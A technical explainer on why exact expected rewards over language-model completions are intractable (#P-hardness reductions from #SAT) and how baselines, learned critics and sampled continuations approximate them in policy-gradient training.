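# Why exact expected values over language-model completions are intractable, and how learned critics approximate them in policy-gradient training

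## The value of a partial answer and its use in training

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. The response ends when a special end-of-sequence token is drawn.

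Developers first train a language model to predict existing text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete responses, a scoring procedure assigns each one a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. For mathematics or code, it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct.

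A response receives its score only at the end, but the algorithm has to adjust probabilities at every token. It therefore helps to know the *value* of a partial response, which is the average score it would receive if the model continued from there. This value can't be observed directly, and computing it exactly means averaging over every possible ending. In practice, training estimates it from samples or with another network, called the *critic*.

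### Generation as a decision process

Researchers usually describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind most reinforcement learning. The language model is the *policy*, written π. The state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) point out that this process is simpler than those usually studied in reinforcement learning. Choosing a token appends it to the prefix, so all the randomness comes from the policy, and a researcher can return to any earlier prefix by feeding the text back in.

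The score of the finished response is the *terminal reward*, R, and every earlier token has a reward of zero. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) follows the same convention for models that learn from AI-generated preference labels. Reinforcement learning in other fields often discounts later rewards. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that virtually all RLHF code omits discounting because the reward applies to the response as a whole, so shrinking the contribution of early tokens would be arbitrary. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is easiest to ignore at first because it complicates the bookkeeping.

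### Value and advantage

The value V(s) of a prefix s is the expected terminal reward if the current policy finishes the response from s. Write sy for the prefix s with the token y added. Then

V(s) = Σ_y π(y|s) V(sy)

The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by each token's probability. Once a response is finished, its value is its reward. The formula therefore works backwards, from the finished responses to the prompt.

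The *advantage* of a token is the change in value that it brings:

A(s, y) = V(sy) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the token was better than the policy's average choice at that point. Since V(s) is that average, the advantages at any prefix, weighted by the token probabilities, add up to zero.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every response is exactly three tokens long. The policy picks *b* with probability 0.4 at each step, regardless of the earlier tokens. The reward is 1 if at least two of the three tokens are *b* and 0 otherwise, so each value is a probability of success.

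After two tokens the values are easy to read off. *bb* has already succeeded, so V(*bb*) = 1. *aa* can no longer succeed, so V(*aa*) = 0. Both *ab* and *ba* need a *b* at the end, which gives each of them 0.4. The recursion does the rest:

V(*b*) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

V(*a*) = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.16

V(start) = 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352

Opening with *b* therefore has an advantage of 0.64 − 0.352 = +0.288, and opening with *a* has an advantage of 0.16 − 0.352 = −0.192. The weighted sum, 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.192, is zero, as it should be.

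The advantages along a response also add up to its reward minus the starting value. For *bba*, they are +0.288, +0.36 and 0, and their sum is 1 − 0.352 = 0.648. Exact values would therefore divide the difference between the actual and expected reward among the tokens that caused it. This calculation covered seven unfinished prefixes and eight finished responses. The same procedure is infeasible for a real model, which has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and may write responses thousands of tokens long.

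### The policy gradient

Write J for the expected reward on a prompt, and let Y run over all complete responses:

J = Σ_Y π(Y) R(Y)

Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises fastest. The reward of a given response does not depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ_Y ∇π(Y) R(Y)

This is correct but not much use. It is a sum over every possible response, and it is no longer an average that sampling could estimate. A one-line identity fixes that. By the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π / π, and so ∇π = π ∇log π. Putting this into the sum brings the probability back:

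∇J = Σ_Y π(Y) R(Y) ∇log π(Y) = E[R(Y) ∇log π(Y)]

Now the gradient is an expectation over the policy's own responses. An algorithm can sample a few of them, multiply each reward by ∇log π(Y) and take the mean, and the result will be right on average however few the samples are. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

∇J = E[Σ_t R ∇log π(y_t|s_t)]

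Here y_t is the token at position t and s_t is the prefix before it. The term ∇log π(y_t|s_t), the *score* of the token, is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the same formula but also divides by the length of the response. Lambert notes that the same factor in another algorithm comes from common coding practice rather than the formal derivation.

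The formula can be checked on the three-token example. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability p of *b* at all three positions through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 0.4, the score of a *b* is 1 − p = 0.6, and the score of an *a* is −p = −0.4. Only successful responses contribute to the expectation, since the others have a reward of zero. Those with two *b*s have a total probability of 0.288 and a summed score of 0.8. The one with three *b*s has a probability of 0.064 and a summed score of 1.8. The expectation is therefore 0.288 × 0.8 + 0.064 × 1.8 = 0.3456. Differentiating the expected reward J = 3p² − 2p³ directly gives the same number, since dJ/dp = 1.44, dp/dθ = 0.24, and their product is 0.3456.

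Values enter through another way of writing the same gradient. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general theorem that for text generation becomes

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_y ∇π(y|s) V(sy)

where d(s) is the probability that a response passes through the prefix s. A change in the parameters also changes which prefixes come up later, and one might expect a messy term for that effect. The theorem shows that no such term appears. In the example each of the three positions contributes 0.1152, for the same total of 0.3456. The prefixes *aa* and *bb* contribute nothing, because by then the last token cannot change the outcome.

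### Why one reward says little about individual tokens

Consider the response *bab*. Its reward is 1, so the sampled gradient multiplies the scores of all three tokens by 1 and pushes each token's probability up. But the middle token, *a*, cut the chance of success from 0.64 to 0.40. The exact advantages of the three tokens are +0.288, −0.24 and +0.6, in order. Similarly, the final token in *bba* gets full credit even though success was already certain.

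This is the *credit assignment problem*. The formula is still right on average, because over many samples an *a* in second place appears in more failures than successes, and the undeserved pushes cancel out. But this takes many samples. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this kind of estimator under the name REINFORCE. The paper found the version with one reward at the end of an episode "especially slow" and attributed this to the method "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

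Long mathematical solutions seem to have the same structure. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the probability of a correct final answer before and after each reasoning step, on a subset of the MATH dataset of competition problems. Most steps changed that probability little or not at all. In one response they show, the model always finished correctly once it had written a single decisive step. A method that gives every token of that response the same credit mostly reinforces text that had no effect on the result.

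Some algorithms treat the whole response as one action with one reward, which Lambert calls the bandit view. They compute a single advantage per response and copy it to every token. The token-level view requires a separate value for each prefix, which a critic estimates.

### Baselines

There is a cheap way to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Take any number B(s) that may depend on the prefix but does not depend on the token chosen next, and subtract it from the reward:

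∇J = E[Σ_t (R − B(s_t)) ∇log π(y_t|s_t)]

Such a number is a *baseline*, and the expected gradient stays exactly the same. To see why, fix a prefix s and average the subtracted part over the next token:

Σ_y π(y|s) B(s) ∇log π(y|s) = B(s) Σ_y ∇π(y|s) = B(s) ∇(Σ_y π(y|s)) = B(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step applies the earlier identity in reverse. The rest of the proof requires only that the probabilities of all tokens sum to one for any parameters. Since the subtracted part averages to zero at each prefix, it also averages to zero over all the prefixes the policy visits.

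The proof requires B(s) to be independent of the chosen token, but not to be a good prediction of anything. A badly trained critic used only as a baseline therefore leaves the gradient correct on average and merely fails to reduce the noise. Using the critic's predictions in place of the reward, however, can introduce bias. Williams stated the independence condition in 1992, and Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) spell it out for language models in *LE CRITIQUE*. A baseline may use extra information, such as a reference solution or other responses to the same prompt, if that information is independent of the current token given the prefix. It may not use later tokens of the same response or the reward that the response received. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) gives a matching condition for baselines built from several sampled responses, which is that each response's baseline must be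 independent of that response's own reward.

The obvious choice for B(s) is V(s). Given a prefix s and a next token y, the reward R averages to V(sy), so R − V(s) averages to the advantage A(s, y). This is why most modern accounts write the policy gradient with the advantage in place of the reward.

Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a scoring procedure gives every response a score between 100 and 101. Without a baseline, each sampled token's update is weighted by a number about a hundred times larger than the differences that matter, and the estimate is accurate only if these large terms cancel across samples. Subtracting 100.5 from every score removes most of this noise. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the baseline as a control variate, a standard device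 in Monte Carlo estimation. Subtracting a control variate, whose average is known, from a noisy quantity reduces the noise if the two are strongly correlated.

The three-token example is small enough to compute the variance exactly. Every row of the table has the same mean, 0.3456.

| Multiplier on each token's score | Variance of the estimate from one response |
|---|---|
| R, with no baseline | 0.272 |
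| R − 0.352, the value of the prompt | 0.086 |
| R − 0.544, the best constant | 0.059 |
| R − V(s), the value of the current prefix | 0.036 |
| A(s, y), the exact advantage | 0.030 |

The variance of a mean is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so using the value of each prefix as a baseline takes about one-seventh as many responses as using no baseline to reach the same variance. Subtracting one number for the whole prompt already achieves most of the absolute reduction in variance. This matters when comparing critics with simpler baselines, although three-token responses are hardly representative of long ones.

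Surprisingly, the table also shows that 0.544 is a better baseline than the average reward of 0.352. Greensmith and colleagues showed that the variance with any baseline equals the smallest achievable variance plus a weighted squared distance from the best baseline. They also showed that the best baseline is an average reward that gives more weight to outcomes with large squared scores, rather than the plain expected reward. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the same result for a constant baseline in language-model training.

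So the exact advantage does not always have the lowest possible variance, although this is commonly stated, including by Lambert. At the first token of the example, if the values one step later are known exactly, using V(start) = 0.352 as the baseline gives a gradient contribution of 0.1728 after a *b* and 0.0768 after an *a*. With a baseline of 0.448, the contribution is 0.1152 in both cases, so it has no variance.

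In practice this correction has not mattered much. The ideal baseline is harder to estimate than the value V, and Williams reported that Dayan's simulations found only a slight gain in speed from using it. Sutton and colleagues recommended using the best available approximation of V as the baseline, and most later work has aimed for that.

### A short history

Training a predictor alongside a policy is an older idea than REINFORCE. Williams credits actor-critic algorithms, which combine a policy (the actor) with a learned predictor of future reward (the critic), to work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson in 1983 and by Sutton in 1984. At the end of the 1990s, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had received relatively little attention. They added that learning a value function to reduce the variance "appears to be essential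 for rapid learning".

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, limits how far each update can move the policy. It normally computes advantages from a critic using generalized advantage estimation, which combines observed rewards with the critic's predictions. PPO became the standard algorithm of early RLHF. Venkatraman and colleagues list Stiennon et al. (2020) and Ouyang et al. (2022) among the projects that paired a language model with a trained critic, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Other algorithms were also in use during this period. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, for example, used REINFORCE with a learned value function as its baseline.

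A critic of this kind takes a lot of memory and compute because it is itself a large language model that needs training. Lambert counts it as one of four models in a PPO run, along with the policy, a frozen copy of the policy for reference, and the reward model. In 2024 two methods without a critic became popular: REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), in the version of Ahmadian and colleagues, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), by Shao and colleagues. Both sample several responses to each prompt and use their average reward as the baseline for all tokens. According to Lambert, GRPO is appealing because it saves the memory that a critic takes up and avoids training a value function from a language model, for which researchers have not established best practices. The success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025 trained with GRPO, did much to spread the approach.

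This was hard to reconcile with the older theory that precise credit assignment matters most when rewards come late. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggested in 2025 that removing PPO's critics did little harm because the critics were so inaccurate on reasoning tasks. PPO improved when they replaced the critic's predictions with averages over sampled continuations. This suggests that the value of a prefix is still useful in training, but that the critic networks predicted it poorly.

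Much of the work since then has tried to fix problems with the critic. Several groups in 2025 and 2026 reported gains from training it for longer before the policy starts to change. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, attribute part of the difficulty to the limited expressiveness of a conventional critic, which has to produce its number in one step, so they let the critic reason in text first. *Start Classifying* (2026) turns the critic's prediction of a number into a classification task. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI, give the critic information that the policy cannot see, such as the correct answer. They also describe how the group methods make training wait for the slowest response in each group, a problem that grows as responses get longer.

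## Complexity proofs that the exact value is hard to compute

The three-token example had only eight possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had scored 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^36 by now.

The length of a response is also not fixed in advance, because the model can draw the end-of-sequence token at any position. Including all the shorter responses raises the count by only about 0.001%, but raising the length limit by one token multiplies the count by 100,000. Without a limit, the sum has infinitely many terms, as Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*.

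Even finding the exact probability of each token K positions from now is intractable by direct summation. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this takes around N^(K−1) evaluations of the model, where N is the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so looking 30 tokens ahead would take about 10^136 evaluations.

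### Why a large sum is not always a hard one

There are too many responses to list them all and add up the results. A shortcut could still exist, since some enormous sums can be computed quickly.

*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes a classic example. The determinant of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, half of them with a minus sign. At n = 20 the sum has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms, yet Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, computes it in a few thousand arithmetic operations. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus. It has as many terms, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

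For text, a shortcut exists when many prefixes lead to the same future. In the three-token example, the prefixes *ab* and *ba* have the same value because each contains one *b* and has one token left. The value of a prefix in this example depends only on its length and its number of *b*s.

This saves almost nothing with three tokens, but a great deal with 1,000. Suppose the reward is 1 if at least 500 of the 1,000 tokens are *b*. There are 2^1000 responses, or about 10^301. A prefix of t tokens contains between 0 and t *b*s, however, so there are only about 500,000 combinations of length and count. Write V(t, k) for the value of any prefix with t tokens and k *b*s. Then

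V(t, k) = 0.4 V(t+1, k+1) + 0.6 V(t+1, k)

The calculation starts from the finished responses, where the value is 1 if k is at least 500 and 0 otherwise, and works back to the prompt. An ordinary laptop can fill in the whole table in about a second. Solving each distinct subproblem once and reusing the answer is called *dynamic programming*. The pair (t, k) is the *state*, a summary of everything about the past that matters for the future.

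Markov chains also have small states. In the simplest kind, the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token, so all prefixes of the same length that end in the same token have the same distribution over continuations. Boyd and colleagues report that looking K steps ahead in a Markov chain with a vocabulary of N tokens takes about K × N² operations. For 30 steps and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 7.6 × 10^10 operations instead of 10^136, although the number of possible sequences is the same in both cases.

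For the exact value to be tractable, the reward must also have a small state. Re and colleagues describe the known tractable cases as those where the model is a finite-state automaton or a context-free grammar and the score is a sum of contributions from separate pieces of the text. If the model is a Markov chain with 100 states and a program with ten memory states can compute the reward, dynamic programming needs to track only 1,000 combinations.

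A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no such summary because it computes next-token probabilities from the entire prefix. Two half-finished solutions to an algebra problem may share their last 50 tokens and still continue differently because one has a minus sign 800 tokens earlier. In general, each prefix is a separate state, so the dynamic-programming table needs one entry per prefix. If the model has a maximum context length of W tokens, the last W tokens are guaranteed to suffice as the state, but they have N^W possible combinations.

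This explains why the standard shortcut fails, but it doesn't show that every shortcut does. Gaussian elimination, for example, computes determinants efficiently, though the method isn't obvious from the determinant formula. The case for hardness therefore rests on a different kind of argument.

### Counting satisfying assignments

Complexity theorists usually use *reduction* to argue that a problem is hard. They show that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for an older problem that almost everyone believes is hard. For expectations over language-model text, the older problem is counting the solutions of a logical formula.

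Take variables that can each be true or false. A *clause* joins some of them, or their negations, with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". For example:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₃)

An assignment of truth values *satisfies* the formula if it makes every clause true. This formula is true exactly when at least two of the three variables are true, so four of the eight assignments satisfy it. This is the same as the success condition in the three-token example, with *b* standing for true.

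SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and #SAT (read "sharp SAT" or "number SAT") is the problem of counting how many it has. Checking one assignment is quick, but each additional variable doubles the number of assignments.

#SAT belongs to a class called #P, which contains the problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution is quick to check. "Quick" here means in *polynomial time*, so that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in #P. #SAT is #P-hard, and so is the permanent, by a theorem of Valiant that Computational Complexity describes.

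Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, reduce #SAT to a question about generated text. They consider any language model that has a polynomial-size description and for which a program can compute the exact probability of any next token in polynomial time. Sampling from such a model is easy because it takes one polynomial-time step per token.

Given a formula with m variables, the proof constructs a model with a vocabulary of five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens and the end-of-sequence token. At each of the first m positions, the model picks 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. These m bits set each variable to true (1) or false (0), and every assignment has probability 1/2^m.

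At position m + 1 the model's next-token rule checks whether the bits satisfy the formula. If they do, the end-of-sequence token has probability 1. If they do not, the model writes one of the two fillers, with probability 1/2 each, and ends the response at the position after that. Responses that encode a satisfying assignment therefore have exactly m + 1 tokens, and all others have m + 2. It follows that

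P(the response has exactly m + 1 tokens) = #SAT / 2^m

where #SAT stands for the number of satisfying assignments. Whoever can compute the probability on the left can multiply it by 2^m and read off the count. For the formula above, the probability is 4/8, and multiplying by 8 gives 4. The model meets both conditions, because its description is little longer than the formula and each next-token probability takes at most one check of the formula. Computing the probability exactly is therefore #P-hard.

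The question concerns only the length of the response, which a program can find for any given text by counting tokens. Pachet and Roy remark that a finite-state machine can recognise the responses of a fixed length, so an easy condition on the text is not enough to make the sum easy to compute. The difficulty comes from the model, whose behaviour at position m + 1 depends on all m bits together.

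The two fillers are there for a companion result about finding the single most probable response. Because the model splits the unsuccessful cases between two fillers, each of those responses is half as probable as a response that encodes a satisfying assignment. Finding the most probable response would therefore reveal whether the formula has a satisfying assignment at all, which makes that search NP-hard. (NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check, and SAT is among the hardest of them.)

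### From counting to values

Pachet and Roy were interested in constrained writing, such as a line of verse with exactly twelve syllables. They do not discuss reinforcement learning, but a result about values follows directly from their construction. If responses with m + 1 tokens receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, the value of the prompt is the probability above.

An even simpler version takes the formula out of the model and puts it into the reward. The prompt states a formula with m variables. The policy ignores its content, writes m bits by flipping a fair coin for each, and stops. The reward is 1 if the bits satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Then

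V(prompt) = Σ_a (1/2^m) R(a) = #SAT / 2^m

where a runs over all 2^m strings of bits. Computing the exact value of a prompt is therefore #P-hard, even with a policy that could hardly be simpler and a reward that takes a moment to check. This version also keeps the policy and the reward procedure fixed and changes only the prompt. Pachet and Roy had to build a new model for each formula. A developer who trains one model on many prompts is in the situation of the simpler version.

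Once the policy has written the first j bits, those variables are fixed, and the prefix's value is the fraction of the remaining 2^(m−j) endings that satisfy the formula. In the example, starting with 1 leaves the condition "x₂ or x₃", which three of the four endings satisfy, so the value is 0.75. Starting with 0 requires both remaining variables to be true, which happens in one of the four endings, so the value is 0.25. These average to the prompt's value of 0.5. Values near the end of a response take less computation because fewer endings remain, but with a vocabulary of 100,000, even two remaining tokens have 10^10 possible combinations.

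The exact advantages used in the policy gradient are also hard to compute, because a fast method for computing them would give the value of the prompt. The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt, so one could choose any m bits as the response, add up the m advantages and subtract the total from the reward to get the value. For the response 111 in the example, the advantages are 0.25, 0.25 and 0 and the reward is 1, so the value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

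Deciding only which of two tokens is better is also hard. Suppose an extra first token selects which of two tests the next m bits must pass. After a 1, the bits must satisfy the formula. After a 0, the bits, read as a binary number, must be less than a chosen number k, which is true of exactly k strings. The 1 is then the better token if the formula has more than k satisfying assignments and the worse one if it has fewer. Binary search over k finds the exact count after about m comparisons. An algorithm that reliably found just the sign of every advantage would therefore also solve #SAT.

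A critic network that computed the exact value for every such prompt in polynomial time would also solve #SAT in polynomial time. Later arguments about what single-pass critics can represent start from this result.

### Two sources of difficulty

Pachet and Roy's construction is hard because the model is complicated, even though the reward is trivial. The coin-flipping construction uses a trivial model and is hard because of its complicated reward. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for a closely related problem.

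They want to steer a model towards text with some property, such as politeness, that a neural network called a verifier can score. The exact method multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the expected score of the text that would follow it, then rescales the results to sum to one. That expected score is the value of the prefix extended by that token, with the verifier's score as the reward. They attribute its intractability to a lack of structure in the model's distribution and, separately, in the verifier.

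Their example for the distribution is the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". The condition depends only on the last word, but computing the probability requires summing over every text that might come before it. For a neural-network verifier, nobody knows an efficient way to update the score of a prefix when one more token arrives, as one can update a running count of *b*s. In general, the network has to process the whole new text.

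Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the problem remains intractable even when the verifier is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The reward in the three-token example is a neuron of this kind, with a weight of 1 for each *b* and a threshold of 2. Dynamic programming works well there because the weights are equal, so many prefixes have the same running total. If each position instead has its own random weight with several hundred digits, two different prefixes of 100 tokens will almost never have the same total, and the table grows as fast as the number of prefixes. Counting the bit strings that reach the threshold is then a version of the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-hard.

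Both difficulties appear in practice, in different proportions. In RLHF, neither the policy nor the reward network has a convenient summary. When the reward is an automatic check of a final answer, most of the difficulty comes from the policy, because the probability of reaching that answer depends on all the reasoning before it.

Ahmed and colleagues simplify both the language model and the verifier so that the expected score can be computed exactly. They sample one response, replace the language model with a distribution that chooses each token independently in the neighbourhood of that response, and replace the verifier with a linear approximation. The resulting formula is exact for the simplified problem but only approximates the true expected score. The approximation was good enough to steer toxicity, sentiment and topic, with over 95% of the generated texts likely to have the desired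 property.

### A second proof, from the spelling of words

Another #P-hardness proof concerns a quantity that looks much simpler, the probability that a model writes a given text. A model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same text can correspond to many sequences. For example, the word "Tokens" can be *Tok* + *ens* or *Tok* + *en* + *s*. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the paper's abstract has more than 10^267 splits under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2.

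The reduction encodes truth values in how the text is split into tokens. The text consists of "abc" repeated once for each variable, followed by one "d" for each clause of the formula. The vocabulary allows "abc" to be split as *a* + *bc*, which stands for true, or *ab* + *c*, which stands for false. The model gives each "d" a probability close to 1 if the assignment satisfies the corresponding clause, and a tiny probability otherwise. Splits that encode satisfying assignments all have the same known probability, and the others add almost nothing to the total. Dividing the total by that known probability and rounding therefore gives the exact number of satisfying assignments.

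Geh and colleagues' proof uses only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This closes a small gap between theory and real models, because Pachet and Roy's construction uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which the output layer of a standard language model cannot produce. Geh and colleagues assume that the class of models is expressive enough to include the distribution they need, though an actual transformer might never behave like that. This concern is much weaker for the coin-flipping version of the value problem, where the policy only has to write random bits and an ordinary program checks the formula.

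### What the proofs leave open

These results show that a fast general method for computing exact values would also give fast solutions to every problem in #P. No one has proved that this is impossible, so the results depend on the assumption that it is, which is a safe one by the standards of the field. A fast algorithm for counting solutions could also tell whether there are any, so its existence would imply P = NP. By Toda's theorem, it would also give fast solutions to every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of apparently harder problems built on top of NP.

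In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a #P-hard sum, in a polynomial number of steps. This algebraic result is unconditional, but it does not settle the question for ordinary computers, because a program can also inspect the digits of its numbers and use them to choose its next step.

Another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has failed. It held that deciding 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments, and OpenAI published another such algorithm. This removes one argument that exact values must take fully exponential time, but it does not affect #P-hardness, because the new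 algorithms are still far from polynomial. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to a power of order n log log n / √(log n), which leaves slightly weaker hypotheses intact. The result does not help in practice either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, when there are as many clauses as variables, even an improved version would be faster than the best older counting methods only on formulas with about 2^420 clauses or more.

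A more important limit for training is that the proofs concern exact values. To recover the number of satisfying assignments from a value, the error must be smaller than 1/2^(m+1), or about 4 × 10^−31 for 100 variables. Training doesn't need such precision. If the true value is 0.50, an estimate of 0.48 is nearly as good, and averaging the rewards of sampled continuations can produce one that close. The hardness matters more when success is very rare, because even deciding whether a value is zero or merely tiny is NP-hard, since the value is above zero exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. But this distinction seldom affects training, because a policy that succeeds once in a billion attempts learns about as little from ordinary sampling as one that never succeeds.

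The proofs also concern the worst case, showing that no fast method handles every policy, reward and prompt, assuming that #P-hard problems have no fast solution. A particular prompt, or even most prompts in a training set, may still be easy. The theorems describe how the required computation grows for methods that have to work in general, so they do not strictly apply to one fixed model with a length limit, which has a finite number of prefixes whose values could all be listed in an enormous table.

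Geh and colleagues found that their problem is much easier on ordinary text than in the worst case. For short strings, they computed the full sum over splits, and it was practically equal to the probability of the standard split. For longer strings, they estimated the sum by sampling, and the estimate was not meaningfully higher than the probability of the standard split in any case they tested. There are exceptions, such as the string "Hypnopaturist", for which one model gave the standard split only 0.04% of the total probability and another split 99.5%. Still, one term usually dominates, which makes the sum easy to approximate even when it has many terms.

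The exact value would be easy to compute if a few continuations carried nearly all the probability. Boyd and colleagues use this idea in a search that collects likely continuations until they cover a chosen share of the total probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, covering most of the probability would also confine the value to a narrow range. Long responses are less likely to have such concentrated probability. If a model is certain about nine tokens out of ten and chooses between two equally likely options for the tenth, it makes 100 such choices over 1,000 tokens, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, equally likely responses. Covering even one percent of the probability would mean listing about 10^28 of them.

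Real values could also be easy to compute if most continuations receive the same reward. For example, after the decisive step in the solution that Kazemnejad and colleagues showed, the value is close to 1, no matter how many ways there are to write the remaining lines. No theorem establishes how common such prefixes are in training, since that depends on the model and the task, so researchers have had to measure it.

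## What sampled continuations can estimate, and at what cost

The simplest substitute for an exact value is the average reward of several sampled continuations. If K independent continuations of the prefix s receive rewards R₁, …, R_K, the *Monte Carlo estimate* is

V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

The continuations are sampled from the policy, so each reward has mean V(s), and so does their average. The average is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of V(s), even with K = 1. Any single estimate may be too high or too low, but the errors average to zero over many repetitions.

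If the reward is either 0 or 1, a single reward has variance V(1 − V), and the average of K independent rewards has variance V(1 − V)/K. The variance is largest at V = 0.5, where the average of 100 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.05. If rewards can also fall between 0 and 1, the variance is no larger for the same V.

The number of possible continuations does not appear in the formula. Opinion polls work the same way, since a random sample of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a city. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, makes the guarantee explicit:

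P(|V̂ − V| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Kε²)

Setting ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives K = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400. With that many continuations, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value with at least 95% confidence, whatever the policy, the reward or the length of the text. The bound is conservative, and about 9,600 continuations are enough in practice, even at V = 0.5. For an error of 0.1, the bound gives only about 185.

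Estimating an expected value by sampling is consistent with the hardness proofs, because each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples. Finding the exact number of satisfying assignments of a 100-variable formula by sampling would take about 10^60 samples.

### Where sampling becomes expensive

When success is rare, a useful estimate takes many continuations. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, so V = 0.001. An estimate of zero is off by only 0.001, but it doesn't show which tokens make success more likely. With K continuations and small V, the standard deviation of the estimate is about V/√(KV). Reducing this to 10% of V takes about 100/V continuations, or 100,000 here. Even a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 3/V, or 3,000.

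Advantages are harder to estimate than values, because an advantage is the difference between two values and the noise in both estimates adds up. Suppose a token raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.51. If we sample K continuations from the prefix without the token and K from the prefix with it, the estimated difference has a variance of about 0.5/K. At K = 5,000 its standard deviation is 0.01, which is as large as the effect. Halving that noise takes 20,000 continuations per prefix.

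The cost also grows with the square of the response length, because a longer response has more prefixes and each prefix has more text left to write. A response of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 prefixes with an average of 5,000 tokens remaining. Nine continuations from each come to

10,000 × 9 × 5,000 = 450 million tokens

With that many tokens, the model could write 45,000 new responses of the same length. When V = 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations still has a standard deviation of 0.17. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per response on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Sampling nine continuations from every prefix of one response of that length would take about 2.4 billion tokens.

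Training does not need an accurate advantage for every token, since the gradient averages over many tokens and responses. Extra continuations are worth sampling only if they reduce the noise in the gradient more than spending the same number of tokens on new responses would. Kazemnejad and colleagues keep the number of extra continuations manageable by sampling them only between reasoning steps.

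### What "unbiased" assumes

The continuations have to be sampled from the policy being evaluated, with the same sampling settings and length limit. If they come from an older version of the policy, their average reward estimates that version's value instead. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each reward by the continuation's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. The corrected estimate is unbiased, but its variance can be much higher because the ratio for a long continuation is a product of thousands of per-token factors.

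A quantity computed from unbiased value estimates can still be biased. For example, if two tokens are equally good and an algorithm picks the one with the higher estimate, that estimate will be too high on average.

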